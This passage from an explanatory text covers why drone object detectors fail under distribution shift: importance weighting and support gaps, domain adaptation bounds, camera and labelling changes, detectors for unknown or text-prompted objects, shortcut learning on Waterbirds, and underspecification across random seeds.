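The equation holds because multiplying P_train(x) by w(x) gives P_use(x). Suppose 10 per cent of the labelled images show dusk, compared with 40 per cent of the images in use, and the detector errs on 20 per cent of dusk images and 2 per cent of daylight ones. The unweighted error is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 per cent. Dusk images get a weight of 4 and daylight images a weight of 2/3, so the weighted error is 0.1 × 4 × 20 + 0.9 × 2/3 × 2 = 9.2 per cent, which is the true error in use. (The images should be held-out ones.)

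Nobody can write down P(x) for photographs, so practical methods estimate the ratio, sometimes from the network's internal features. The estimate also gets less reliable as the weights grow. If only 10 of 10,000 labelled images showed dusk, each would have a weight of 400, and those ten would represent 40 per cent of all flying.

The method fails if there are no dusk images at all. The ratio for a dusk image has zero in the denominator, but the program never computes it, because it only computes weights for images it has. Daylight images get a weight of 0.6, so the weighted error is 1.2 per cent. This is lower than the unweighted estimate of 2 per cent, while the true figure is still 9.2 per cent. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which brings the estimate back to 2 per cent but still leaves out errors on dusk images.

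Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that importance weighting underestimates every model's expected loss in use when the support in use extends beyond the support in training. The support of a distribution is the set of examples with a probability above zero. The expected loss in use then includes loss on examples that training could not have contained, which importance weighting leaves out. This missing part is positive for any loss that is always above zero, such as the usual training loss for classifiers, so for these losses the estimate is always too low.

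They illustrate the problem with red and blue points in four squares, with training data from only the two squares on the left. In one layout of the colours, a model trained with importance weighting also handled the right-hand squares, but in another it failed completely. Their method first sorts a small labelled sample from the new setting into examples that resemble the training data and examples that do not. It uses the first group to compute weights and adds the second group directly to training. With one labelled point per square, it worked in both layouts. The delivery company would similarly need to obtain and label some pictures of herons, since no weighting of crows and gulls can replace them.

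Gaps in support often begin with how people collect data. *LRDDv3* discarded video clips in which the drone left the frame for periods or moved too little to give varied backgrounds. This filtering is reasonable, but it makes hovering drones rarer in the data than in the sky. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) notes that driving datasets contain far more daytime images than night-time ones. Fang and colleagues add that the standard statistical tests for shift cannot show whether a shift includes a gap in support.

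### Rare inputs in an average

Suppose a detector errs on 2 per cent of familiar inputs and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and 1 per cent of the inputs in use are unfamiliar. Its overall error is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60 = 2.58 per cent

The unfamiliar 1 per cent of inputs cause 23 per cent of all errors but raise the average error rate by only 0.6 points. A test on 10,000 independent images could not reliably detect that difference, because its guaranteed margin is 1.4 points.

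Relying on average error can also lead a team to choose the wrong improvement. Halving the error on familiar inputs would lower the average to 1.59 per cent, while removing every error on unfamiliar inputs would lower it only to 1.98 per cent. A team that ranks its models by average error will therefore prefer the first improvement, even if the familiar errors are boxes a few pixels off and the unfamiliar ones are missed birds. If the drone later moves to a place where 10 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, the original detector will err on 7.8 per cent of all inputs.

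### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how far error can rise when a model moves from a source setting, which supplied labelled data, to a target setting, which supplied only unlabelled data. Their answer covers models that choose between two labels. For any model h in a set H of possible models, and leaving out a term for the limited number of images,

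E_target(h) ≤ E_source(h) + ½d + λ

E_source(h) is the model's expected error on new data from the source, which a held-out test estimates.

The divergence, d, compares how often two models in H disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models.

Finally, λ is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint model, h*, which is the model in H that minimises this sum.

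The bound follows from combining three inequalities. If h is wrong about a target image, either h* is also wrong about it or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target images. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on source images. Whenever they disagree on a source image, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on source images is at most the sum of their source errors.

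Measuring d requires no labels, because it only involves disagreement between models. A developer trains a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it misclassifies a fraction a of the source images and a fraction b of the target images, ½d is roughly 1 − (a + b). The value is approximate because finding the best classifier is usually computationally infeasible. If daylight and dusk images are so different that the classifier errs on only 5 per cent of each, ½d is about 0.90. A detector with 4 per cent source error then has a guaranteed target error of at most 94 per cent plus λ, which is almost no guarantee. If the images are so alike that the classifier errs on 45 per cent of each, the limit falls to 14 per cent plus λ.

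One of the two error rates in λ is measured on target images, so λ cannot be computed without the correct labels for those images. Suppose the source annotators labelled model gliders "aircraft" and the company's new customer counts them as drones. Even if the images were identical in both settings, making d zero, every model would be wrong about gliders in one setting or the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that such bounds generally include terms for divergence and for the best joint error, and warns that eliminating the divergence may not be enough.

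Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that a cleverer algorithm cannot overcome this. In their simplest example, source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. Each model in H, the set of models being considered, splits the line at one place and gives each side a different label. The divergence between source and target can be made as small as one likes, and H contains one model that is perfect on the source and another that is perfect on the target. This counts as pure input shift, because no point has two different labels. Yet the best source model gets nearly every target point wrong. Photographs raise the same difficulty. Exactly the same picture almost never appears in both settings, so assuming that identical images have identical labels rules out very little.

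The same paper gives pairs of tasks that look identical from the training data, but reweighting the source images greatly helps performance on one and greatly harms it on the other.

Most researchers assume that λ is small. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) cautions that a popular family of methods can change λ without measuring it. These methods reduce the divergence by training a network until its internal features look alike in both settings. If they do this by giving a bird at dusk similar features to a drone in daylight, λ increases.

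The theorem does not apply to object detectors. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that a detector returns a set of boxes, that mean average precision is not an average of separate errors, and that a detector's later stages work on candidate boxes produced by the same model. Retraining therefore changes the inputs to those later stages, while the theorem assumes a fixed input distribution. The bound is best used as a list of what can go wrong.

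A company can estimate a finished model's error rate in the new setting by labelling a sample of images from that setting. With 400 independent labelled images, Hoeffding's bound gives the error rate to within 6.8 points, and the company doesn't need to know d or λ.

### Changes in the camera

Images of the same scene can differ because of how the camera captures and processes them. A sensor records light through colour filters at a certain exposure and precision, and software converts the readings into an ordinary 8-bit picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes the side effects of this conversion. Demosaicing, which fills in the colours that each pixel did not record, can create false colours and blur fine patterns. Tone mapping compresses the brightness range and loses detail in the darkest and brightest areas. Strong sharpening amplifies noise and puts halos round edges. A halo two pixels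 wide hardly matters on a nearby car, but it is large relative to a ten-pixel bird.

In *RAWild*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on three collections of unprocessed sensor images, then varied the colour temperature of the light, the exposure and the number of bits per pixel. Accuracy dropped sharply as each moved away from its training value. Real cameras can differ greatly, and one of the sensors recorded 24 bits per pixel while another recorded 16. Unprocessed images vary more between cameras than ordinary pictures do, so accuracy would probably drop less for a drone that uses ordinary pictures.

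Many thermal cameras use automatic gain control, which changes the relation between temperature and brightness from frame to frame. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* shows a detector losing a drone after an abrupt change of contrast, although the drone was still visible. In other recordings, the camera had overlaid text such as the time on the image, and a detector reported some of the characters as drones.

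The same paper compares two thermal cameras that filmed the same flights, training detectors on harbour footage and testing them on campus footage. A detector trained on the second camera scored an mAP of 0.614 on footage from the first, close to the 0.625 of a detector trained on the first. The loss was much larger in the other direction, where a detector trained on the first camera scored 0.459 on footage from the second, against 0.690 for one trained on the second. The cameras also differed in viewpoint and field of view, so the sensors may not account for the whole loss. A detector's success in moving from one camera to another is therefore poor evidence about how the reverse move will go.

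Exposure settings alone can shift the inputs. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by varying the light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture of a physical camera. Earlier work had simulated such changes, and its results did not carry over well to real ones. A software update that alters exposure or tone mapping could therefore shift the inputs of every drone in a fleet at once, and testing on artificially darkened copies of old test images might not reveal the effect.

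### Changes in how people draw boxes

People who label drones disagree about where a drone ends. Some draw the box tightly round the body, and others include the arms and the blur of the propellers. If the body is 12 pixels square and the whole drone is 18 pixels square, two boxes with the same centre have an IoU of 144/324, or 0.44. A detector that perfectly reproduced the body-only boxes would score zero against the whole-drone boxes if a match required an IoU of at least 0.5.

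*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* tested two detectors on a dataset from Hamburg. One was trained on that dataset and the other on *LRDDv3*, which has looser bounding boxes. The detector trained on *LRDDv3* had a higher mAP at a required overlap of 0.25 (0.746 against 0.685), but a lower mAP averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95 (0.358 against 0.495). The paper attributes this reversal partly to the different box conventions.

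Automated labelling can also introduce errors. *LRDDv3* labelled the colour images by hand, starting from boxes suggested by a detector, then used a script to rescale and crop the resulting boxes for the paired thermal images. Some boxes in the dataset have little or no overlap with the drone. The script is a plausible cause, since any misalignment between the two cameras would shift the thermal boxes off their targets.

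Datasets also define classes differently. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares three driving datasets. Cityscapes has separate boxes for a cyclist and the bicycle, while Waymo and nuImages put both in one box but give it different class names. Waymo's single class "vehicle" covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. Kennerley and colleagues translated the labels of other datasets into the target dataset's conventions before training, which raised average precision by up to 4.8 points over methods that had a detector label the extra images. *ParisLuco3D* (2023), which concerns laser scans of streets, gives the example of a bicycle lane that is labelled "road" in one dataset and "sidewalk" in another.

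*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that annotators leave objects unboxed far more often than they misplace a box or assign the wrong class, and that errors are more frequent for small objects. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, boxes are missing partly because annotators often drew one box round a crowd. A flock of distant birds is hard to label because the birds are both small and crowded together. If annotators box 80 of 100 birds and miss the 20 faintest, a detector that finds all 100 will have a measured precision of 80 per cent, while one that misses the same 20 will get a perfect score.

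## What a detector does with an object it was never taught

The delivery company's original detector has four classes: aircraft, drone, mast and wire. When a bird flies in front of the camera, the network runs the same calculation as on any other frame, and no step checks whether the training images contained anything similar.

The network first computes features, which are the responses of its learned filters to each part of the image. Training adjusted the filters to pick out aircraft, drones, masts and wires, but many also respond to the edges of a bird's dark body and thin wings. The network then produces candidate boxes, one of which may fit the bird well because small dark objects against the sky have much the same outline.

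Each candidate box gets a raw score z for every class. Many detectors convert these scores into confidence values with the softmax function. For output k out of K,

p(k) = e^(z_k) / [e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)]

The confidence values are always positive and add up to 1. Suppose the box around the bird gets the raw scores in the second column below. The other columns give these values for a network with only the four classes, and for networks that also have a "no object" output with a raw score of 2 or 5.

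| Output | Raw score | Four classes only | "No object" scores 2 | "No object" scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone | 3 | 0.862 | 0.654 | 0.117 |
| aircraft | 1 | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| mast | −1 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| wire | −2 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| no object | 2 or 5 | – | 0.241 | 0.864 |

A network with only four classes (drone, aircraft, mast and wire) has to divide all its confidence about a bird among four wrong answers, and "drone" gets 0.86. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so subtracting 10 from every score would leave the confidence values unchanged. The 0.86 therefore means that the bird looks more like a drone than like the other three classes, though it may still look very little like a drone.

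A "no object" output gives the network an alternative to the classes it was taught. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a drone if the "no object" score is 2 and reports nothing if it is 5. Some detectors instead convert each class score separately, with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so all four values can be low at once. However, they are also low for empty sky, so low values do not distinguish a bird from empty sky.

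### What each outcome means for avoidance

If the detector returns no box, the tracker and steering software have no information about the bird, and the drone stays on course. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk for cars. Driving datasets consist mostly of common urban objects, so a detector trained on them may misclassify a kangaroo or miss it.

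A box with the wrong class still shows where the bird is in the image, but the class affects what the drone does next. If the software estimates distance from the usual size of each class, mistaking a bird 40 metres away for a small drone will make it place the bird too close, and it may turn the drone away too early. Mistaking the bird for an aeroplane will make it place the bird more than a kilometre away, and it may do nothing. The label "mast" would imply that the bird is stationary.

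A box labelled "unknown" is useful if the steering software has a rule for it, such as keeping clear of anything unidentified. The label gives no typical size, so the software cannot infer the distance from a single image. It can still estimate the time to collision from how fast the box grows. If an object approaching at a steady speed grows from 10 to 11 pixels wide in 0.4 seconds, it will arrive in another 4 seconds. For such a small object, though, an error of one pixel in either box would ruin the estimate.

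In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fixed class list leads to a wrong label. They gave a detector 20 classes and checked its output for 15,704 objects of other classes in a test set of everyday photographs. For 67.3 per cent of these objects, at least one candidate box fitted well, and every box that fitted got one of the 20 labels. No candidate box fitted the other 32.7 per cent. The detector labelled trucks "car" in 66 per cent of cases. These figures include labels of any confidence. A working system drops low-confidence labels, so it would report fewer wrong labels and miss more objects.

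### How training suppresses unlabelled objects

During training, the program compares each candidate box with the boxes that people have drawn. In a detector with a "no object" output, the correct answer for a candidate that matches none of them is usually "no object", whether it contains an unlabelled bird or a patch of sky.

The effect on the network follows from the loss function. With softmax and the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score of output k is

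∂L/∂z_k = p(k) − t(k)

where t(k) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other output. Suppose the bird in the table appears in a training image without a label, and "no object" scores 2. The derivative is 0.241 − 1 = −0.759 for "no object" and 0.654 for "drone". Training therefore raises the "no object" score and lowers the "drone" score. After enough unlabelled birds, the network's output will look like the last column of the table.

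The company's detector doesn't learn to ignore birds that never appear in its training images, so it might report some of them as drones because they look similar. If the company added pictures of masts with unlabelled gulls in the background, the detector would start to learn to ignore gulls.

Unlabelled birds are a problem in public data too. *SynDroneVision* (Lenhard, Weinmann and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 public datasets for drone detection. Three contain birds, but only two label them. The third is the Drone-vs-Bird challenge set, whose 77 training videos average 1,384 frames and have labels only for the drones.

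This suppression can also make a detector worse at finding drones. In *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data*, Wisniewski, Rana and colleagues (2024) added unlabelled simulated birds to their training images to match the challenge data. Average precision for drones on the real challenge videos fell from 49.7 to 40.3 per cent, although they had expected the birds to help. Adding cubes, cones and other simple shapes instead gave 48.2 per cent. The likely reason is that distant birds and drones look alike, so a network that learns to reject birds also rejects some drones.

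### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common type, do not always become less confident as inputs become less familiar. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, t) between its layers, which replaces negative values with zero.

The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the score of each class k is αa_k + b_k. The class with the largest a_k eventually outscores the others by a margin that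 grows with α, so softmax gives it a confidence that approaches 1.

For example, suppose the score for "drone" is 2α + 1 and the score for "aircraft" is α + 3. When α is 1, "aircraft" leads with a confidence of 0.73. When α is 10, the scores are 21 and 13, and "drone" leads with a confidence of 0.9997. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that α must be larger before confidence gets this high, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit. The proof needs the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in the region. It does not specify which output scores highest. In a detector, that output could be "no object", so the detector could miss a very unfamiliar object with near-certain confidence.

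The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and nobody can scale them forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real images. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. They trained another to spread its confidence evenly on random noise, including the nearby images on which it was most confident. An even spread over ten classes would give each a confidence of 0.1. The table gives the average confidence of the top class:

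| Test images | Standard training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the familiar classes | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Random noise, smoothed | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other classes | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The standard network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but its confidence was still far above 0.1. Extra training on noise nearly solved the problem for noise and helped greatly with house numbers. It did not change the average for CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble the training data most. A bird in the sky is more like the CIFAR-100 case than like noise, so the extra training would probably do little for the delivery drone.

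Some kinds of classifier do not give high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored training examples, give nearly equal confidence to every class when the input is far from all of those examples.

An unfamiliar object can also share one distinctive part with a familiar one. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector labelling a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a triangular part shaped like a traffic cone. This resemblance is a plausible explanation for the error, though a single example cannot confirm it. If it is correct, the network had learned to treat the triangular part as good evidence for a helicopter, which worked well on the training images because they contained few or no other objects of that shape.

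### The same mistake in every frame

A drone's camera records many frames of an approaching object, so missing it in one frame may not matter. If a detector has 90 per cent recall per frame and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses an object in ten consecutive frames is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion.

Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of objects in every frame and never finds the other 10 per cent. Its recall per frame is still 90 per cent, but the chance of missing an object ten times in a row is one in ten, a billion times higher than if the misses were independent. An unfamiliar bird could easily be among the objects it never finds. The bird's shape and colouring change little between frames, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next one, and a higher frame rate would only add more misses.

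Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Some are isolated, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct them. Others occur because the training data contained few similar examples or because the task is harder for that kind of input, and these tend to continue into the next frame. Tracking software such as a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements over time, relies on errors in different frames being uncorrelated. This holds for isolated errors but not for those caused by unfamiliar objects. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend checking the average error separately for different ranges of operating conditions, since a good overall average can hide poor performance in one of them.

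Tracking can also make a wrong label look more reliable, because a tracker confirms an object after repeated detections. On the Drone-vs-Bird videos, Akyon and colleagues' drone tracker produced 213 tracks of drones and 112 of birds. Each bird track joined detections from successive frames into what looked like one steadily moving drone. Classifiers later separated the two, but they were trained on labelled bird tracks, which the delivery company does not have.

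### Detectors with a label for unknown objects

An open-set detector should reject objects outside its class list or label them "unknown". An open-world detector should also learn new classes once people have labelled examples of them. The main difficulty is that nobody can supply labelled examples of every unknown object, so training has to rely on the known ones.

Some detectors learn to find untaught objects using pseudo-labels, which are labels the program assigns itself. RandBox, an open-world detector, ranks the candidate boxes that match no labelled object and treats the highest-ranked ones as "unknown" during training, though some of these may contain only background. Other detectors learn objectness, a measure of how much a region resembles objects in general. PROB, for example, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the network's internal features and uses it to estimate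 objectness without pseudo-labels.

NEST takes a third approach. It trains part of the network to predict how well each candidate box fits an object of any kind. For candidate i, the prediction is s_i and the target is IoU_i, the box's highest overlap with any labelled object. The loss is the average of |s_i − IoU_i| over the candidates whose overlap exceeds a set minimum. A box around an unlabelled bird overlaps no labelled object, so the loss excludes it and training does not push this part of the network to give birds a low score.

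Zhang and colleagues found that their detector needed such a score. They first gave the 20-class detector one extra output, "not known", for everything outside the list, including background. Nearly all the unknown objects that had a well-fitting box got the new label, but the detector reported only 0.5 per cent of all unknown objects. It could keep only 100 boxes per image, and background boxes crowded out the unknown objects because they tended to score higher. The median confidence for "not known" was 0.84 on background and 0.69 on unknown objects, probably because an unknown object often resembles a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse. Reversing the ranking raised the share of unknown objects found to 37.6 per cent, and ranking by NEST's predicted fit raised it to 43.5 per cent. Mean average precision on the known classes was 62.4, compared with 63.3 for the detector without the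 "not known" label.

Across three benchmarks, NEST found between 29.8 and 43.5 per cent of unknown objects, while the best earlier detector in each test found between 13.2 and 31.9 per cent. NEST did better partly because it used more of the 100 boxes for unknown objects. When the detectors used the same number of boxes for unknown objects, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many.

These figures are a large improvement but still too low for a drone to depend on. More than half of the unknown objects went unreported, even though they were everyday things in ordinary photographs, many much larger than a ten-pixel bird. The measure also doesn't count false alarms, and a detector that outputs up to 100 boxes for every image could make a drone swerve constantly.

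NEST is also meant to place each unknown object in a broader category, such as "animal" or "vehicle". This would help with avoidance, since an animal may move on its own. With 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, it both found and correctly categorised 27 per cent of the unknown objects.

### Detectors prompted with text

An open-vocabulary detector takes a list of names along with the image. It converts each name and each image region into a list of numbers called an embedding, then gives each region the name with the most similar embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and words closer together, so the detector can often find classes for which nobody drew boxes. The delivery company could add "bird" to the list of names without retraining the detector.

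According to *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025), Detic trains on both ordinary detection data and pictures that have only a class label. OWLv2 matches words from image captions to regions and trains on the resulting boxes, while Grounding DINO also learns from phrases that describe particular objects. The same paper notes that users of these detectors still have to design prompts carefully around the objects they expect. *Vague2Detect* (2026) likewise finds that such detectors need explicit names or close synonyms, so a vague prompt such as "anything I could hit" may not work.

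An open-vocabulary detector looks for the classes named in its prompt, so an object missing from the prompt is still unknown to it. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested seven of these detectors on 4,952 everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. They ran every photograph twice, once with all 80 names and once with only the names of classes absent from it, so every detection in the second run was an error. The detectors averaged between 20 and 300 of these errors per image, although this count includes detections with very low confidence.

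Raising the confidence threshold did not solve the problem. When Miller and colleagues chose a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct detections from the first run, between 78 and 94 per cent of the detections that remained were errors from the second run. The test is severe because it removes every correct name in half the runs. Even so, confidence did not separate correct names from wrong ones well enough for a drone that must miss very little.

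### Whether a large vocabulary removes the problem

Miller and colleagues found that listing more object names in the prompt worsened detection, both for objects on the list and for those missing from it. A longer list is more likely to include the right name, and a list of every possible object would in principle leave nothing unknown. But longer lists also include more wrong names that fit almost as well. For a small dark shape in the sky, these might include "kite", "glider", "balloon" and "plastic bag".

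The detector must also have learned what the object behind each name looks like. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how well image-and-text models classify a concept with how often that concept occurred in their pretraining data, the large collection of pictures and text they first learned from. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. For instance, if going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds five points, adding another five takes 10,000 examples in total, and five more takes 100,000. Accuracy was lowest for concepts that never occurred in the pretraining data.

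These results are for classifying whole pictures, and detecting small objects is harder. A text-prompted detector has probably learned a lot about birds, because "bird" is a common word. But if most of the training pictures are close-ups, the word's frequency is a poor predictor of how well the detector will recognise a ten-pixel bird filmed from a drone.

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 100 datasets with concepts that are uncommon on the internet. Grounding DINO scored 49.2 mAP on an earlier benchmark of more common concepts but only 16 on this one, and less than 2 per cent on some difficult medical images. The benchmark deliberately favours cases in which a class name is not enough, so it does not measure typical performance. Pretraining still helped. After further training on about ten labelled examples per class, Grounding DINO clearly outperformed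 smaller detectors trained on the same examples. The company would probably need fewer bird pictures if it started from such a model, but it would still need some.

Robicheaux and colleagues also tested general multimodal models, which handle both text and images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the specialised open-vocabulary detectors, possibly because the general models do not give a confidence score for each box. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

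Published scores can also make these models look better than they would be in use. The reported score for Qwen2.5-VL on the earlier benchmark came from prompts that named only the classes present in each image, which greatly reduces false alarms. A drone's operator could not write such prompts, because nobody knows in advance whether the next frame will contain a bird.

Even a model that recognises every bird would be no help if it responded too slowly. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a December 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude was connected to a small indoor drone and asked to find a picture on a wall. Getting an image took about 0.5 seconds, estimating distances took 0.1 seconds and Claude's decision took 5.6 seconds, for a total of about 6.2 seconds. In that time, the camera would record about 186 frames at 30 frames per second,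 and a hawk flying at 50 metres per second would cover 310 metres. A drone that spotted the hawk at 200 metres would be hit before Claude had answered. A smaller model on board could respond faster, but a drone can carry little extra weight and supply little extra power.

To prevent collisions, Gorpynich used a model separate from Claude to estimate the distance to everything in the picture, and a simple program blocked any move that would end within 0.35 metres of an object. This check needs no class list, so the drone can keep away from an object without identifying it. However, the program could only block the drone's own moves, so it could not make the drone dodge a bird flying towards it. The distance model is itself a trained network, so it could also make mistakes on unfamiliar objects.

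## Why models with equal test scores fail differently in new settings

Suppose the delivery company adds "bird" to its detector's class list and collects pictures to train it. Its staff film the drones on clear summer days, when flying is easy, and the birds during a grey autumn. Two rules now separate the classes perfectly, one based on the object's shape and the other on the colour of the sky:

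| Picture | Number in training | Number in use | Shape rule | Sky rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone, blue sky | 500 | 250 | right | right |
| drone, grey sky | 0 | 250 | right | wrong |
| bird, blue sky | 0 | 250 | right | wrong |
| bird, grey sky | 500 | 250 | right | right |

Both rules score 100 per cent on the training pictures and on any held-out pictures from the same filming days. In use, the shape rule still scores 100 per cent, but the sky rule scores 50, no better than guessing. The sky is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. An imperfect shortcut can still score as well as shape. If the sky predicted the wrong label in 5 per cent of the pictures, the sky rule would score 95 per cent, as would a shape rule that failed on the blurriest 5 per cent of objects.

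Training can increase the weight on any feature that predicts the label, and it can give the background more weight than the object. For example, suppose a simple model computes the score a × shape + b × sky, where a positive score means "drone" and both weights start at zero. Shape is +1 for a drone and −1 for a bird. The sky fills most of the picture, so its signal is stronger, at +3 for blue and −3 for grey. Every training picture shows either a drone against a blue sky or a bird against a grey one, so the two signals always have the same sign, and the derivative of the loss with respect to b is three times that with respect to a. Training therefore makes b three times as large as a. For a drone against a grey sky, the score is a − 9a = −8a, which is negative, so the model classifies the drone as a bird.

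*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the effect with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the objects moved, because it had learned the objects' locations. The architecture mattered, since a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from familiar hospitals but poorly in those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

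### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset with a known shortcut, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, about 95 per cent of each kind appear on the matching background, leaving 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures.

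A standard network reached 100 per cent training accuracy in all four combinations of bird and background. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, was 60.0 per cent. The average is high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of that set, so getting 40 per cent of them wrong adds only about 0.5 points to the average error. The network had fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but had not learned a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

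Sagawa and colleagues then tried group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. On its own, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9 per cent. A network that already fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, which leaves group DRO little to reduce. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this perfect fit and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6 per cent. Without group DRO, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3 per cent, because the network fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Giving small groups extra weight raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5 per cent.

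Later methods improved on this only slightly when the training data contained some exceptions. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists 92.9 per cent for deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the network's last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. A harder test is to remove the exceptions altogether, as Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, did:

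| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with the 240 exceptions (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Background swapping | about 93 | 92.2 |

Group DRO and DFR need examples that break the correlation, and without them they did worse than standard training. Background swapping creates such examples. Roder and Schweighofer roughly marked the bird in 287 pictures and trained a small network to find it in the rest. Their program then filled the holes where the birds had been and pasted each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

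Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also passed 90 per cent without exceptions. They used composite pictures to train two large image-and-text models to give the same bird the same embedding on many backgrounds. This raised worst-group accuracy from 24.5 to 91.8 per cent for one model and from 21.9 to 92.7 per cent for the other. Ordinary classification training on the same pictures reached 71.4 and 76.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from the pictures and the rest from the new training objective.

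These scores may overstate progress on real photographs, because both methods paste birds onto backgrounds, which is also how Waterbirds was made. However, Zaazou and Thomas also tested their method on natural photographs of similar-looking birds, where it raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original models. Waterbirds also has only two kinds of background. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested many more groups in *Stylized Meta-Album* and found that the ranking of methods changed, although simply balancing the groups remained competitive. A company therefore has reason to be wary of choosing a method by its Waterbirds score.

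Large-scale pretraining does not remove the problem either. Roder and Schweighofer tested three general models on Waterbirds without training them on it. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5 per cent for CLIP and 38.0 per cent for SAM3. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6 per cent when prompted to ignore the background, but did much worse without that prompt.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Models can also diverge when nobody has planted a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet with the same data, architecture and settings. Only the random seed differed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests,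 which check behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out:

| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Images with very low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9 | 0.2 |

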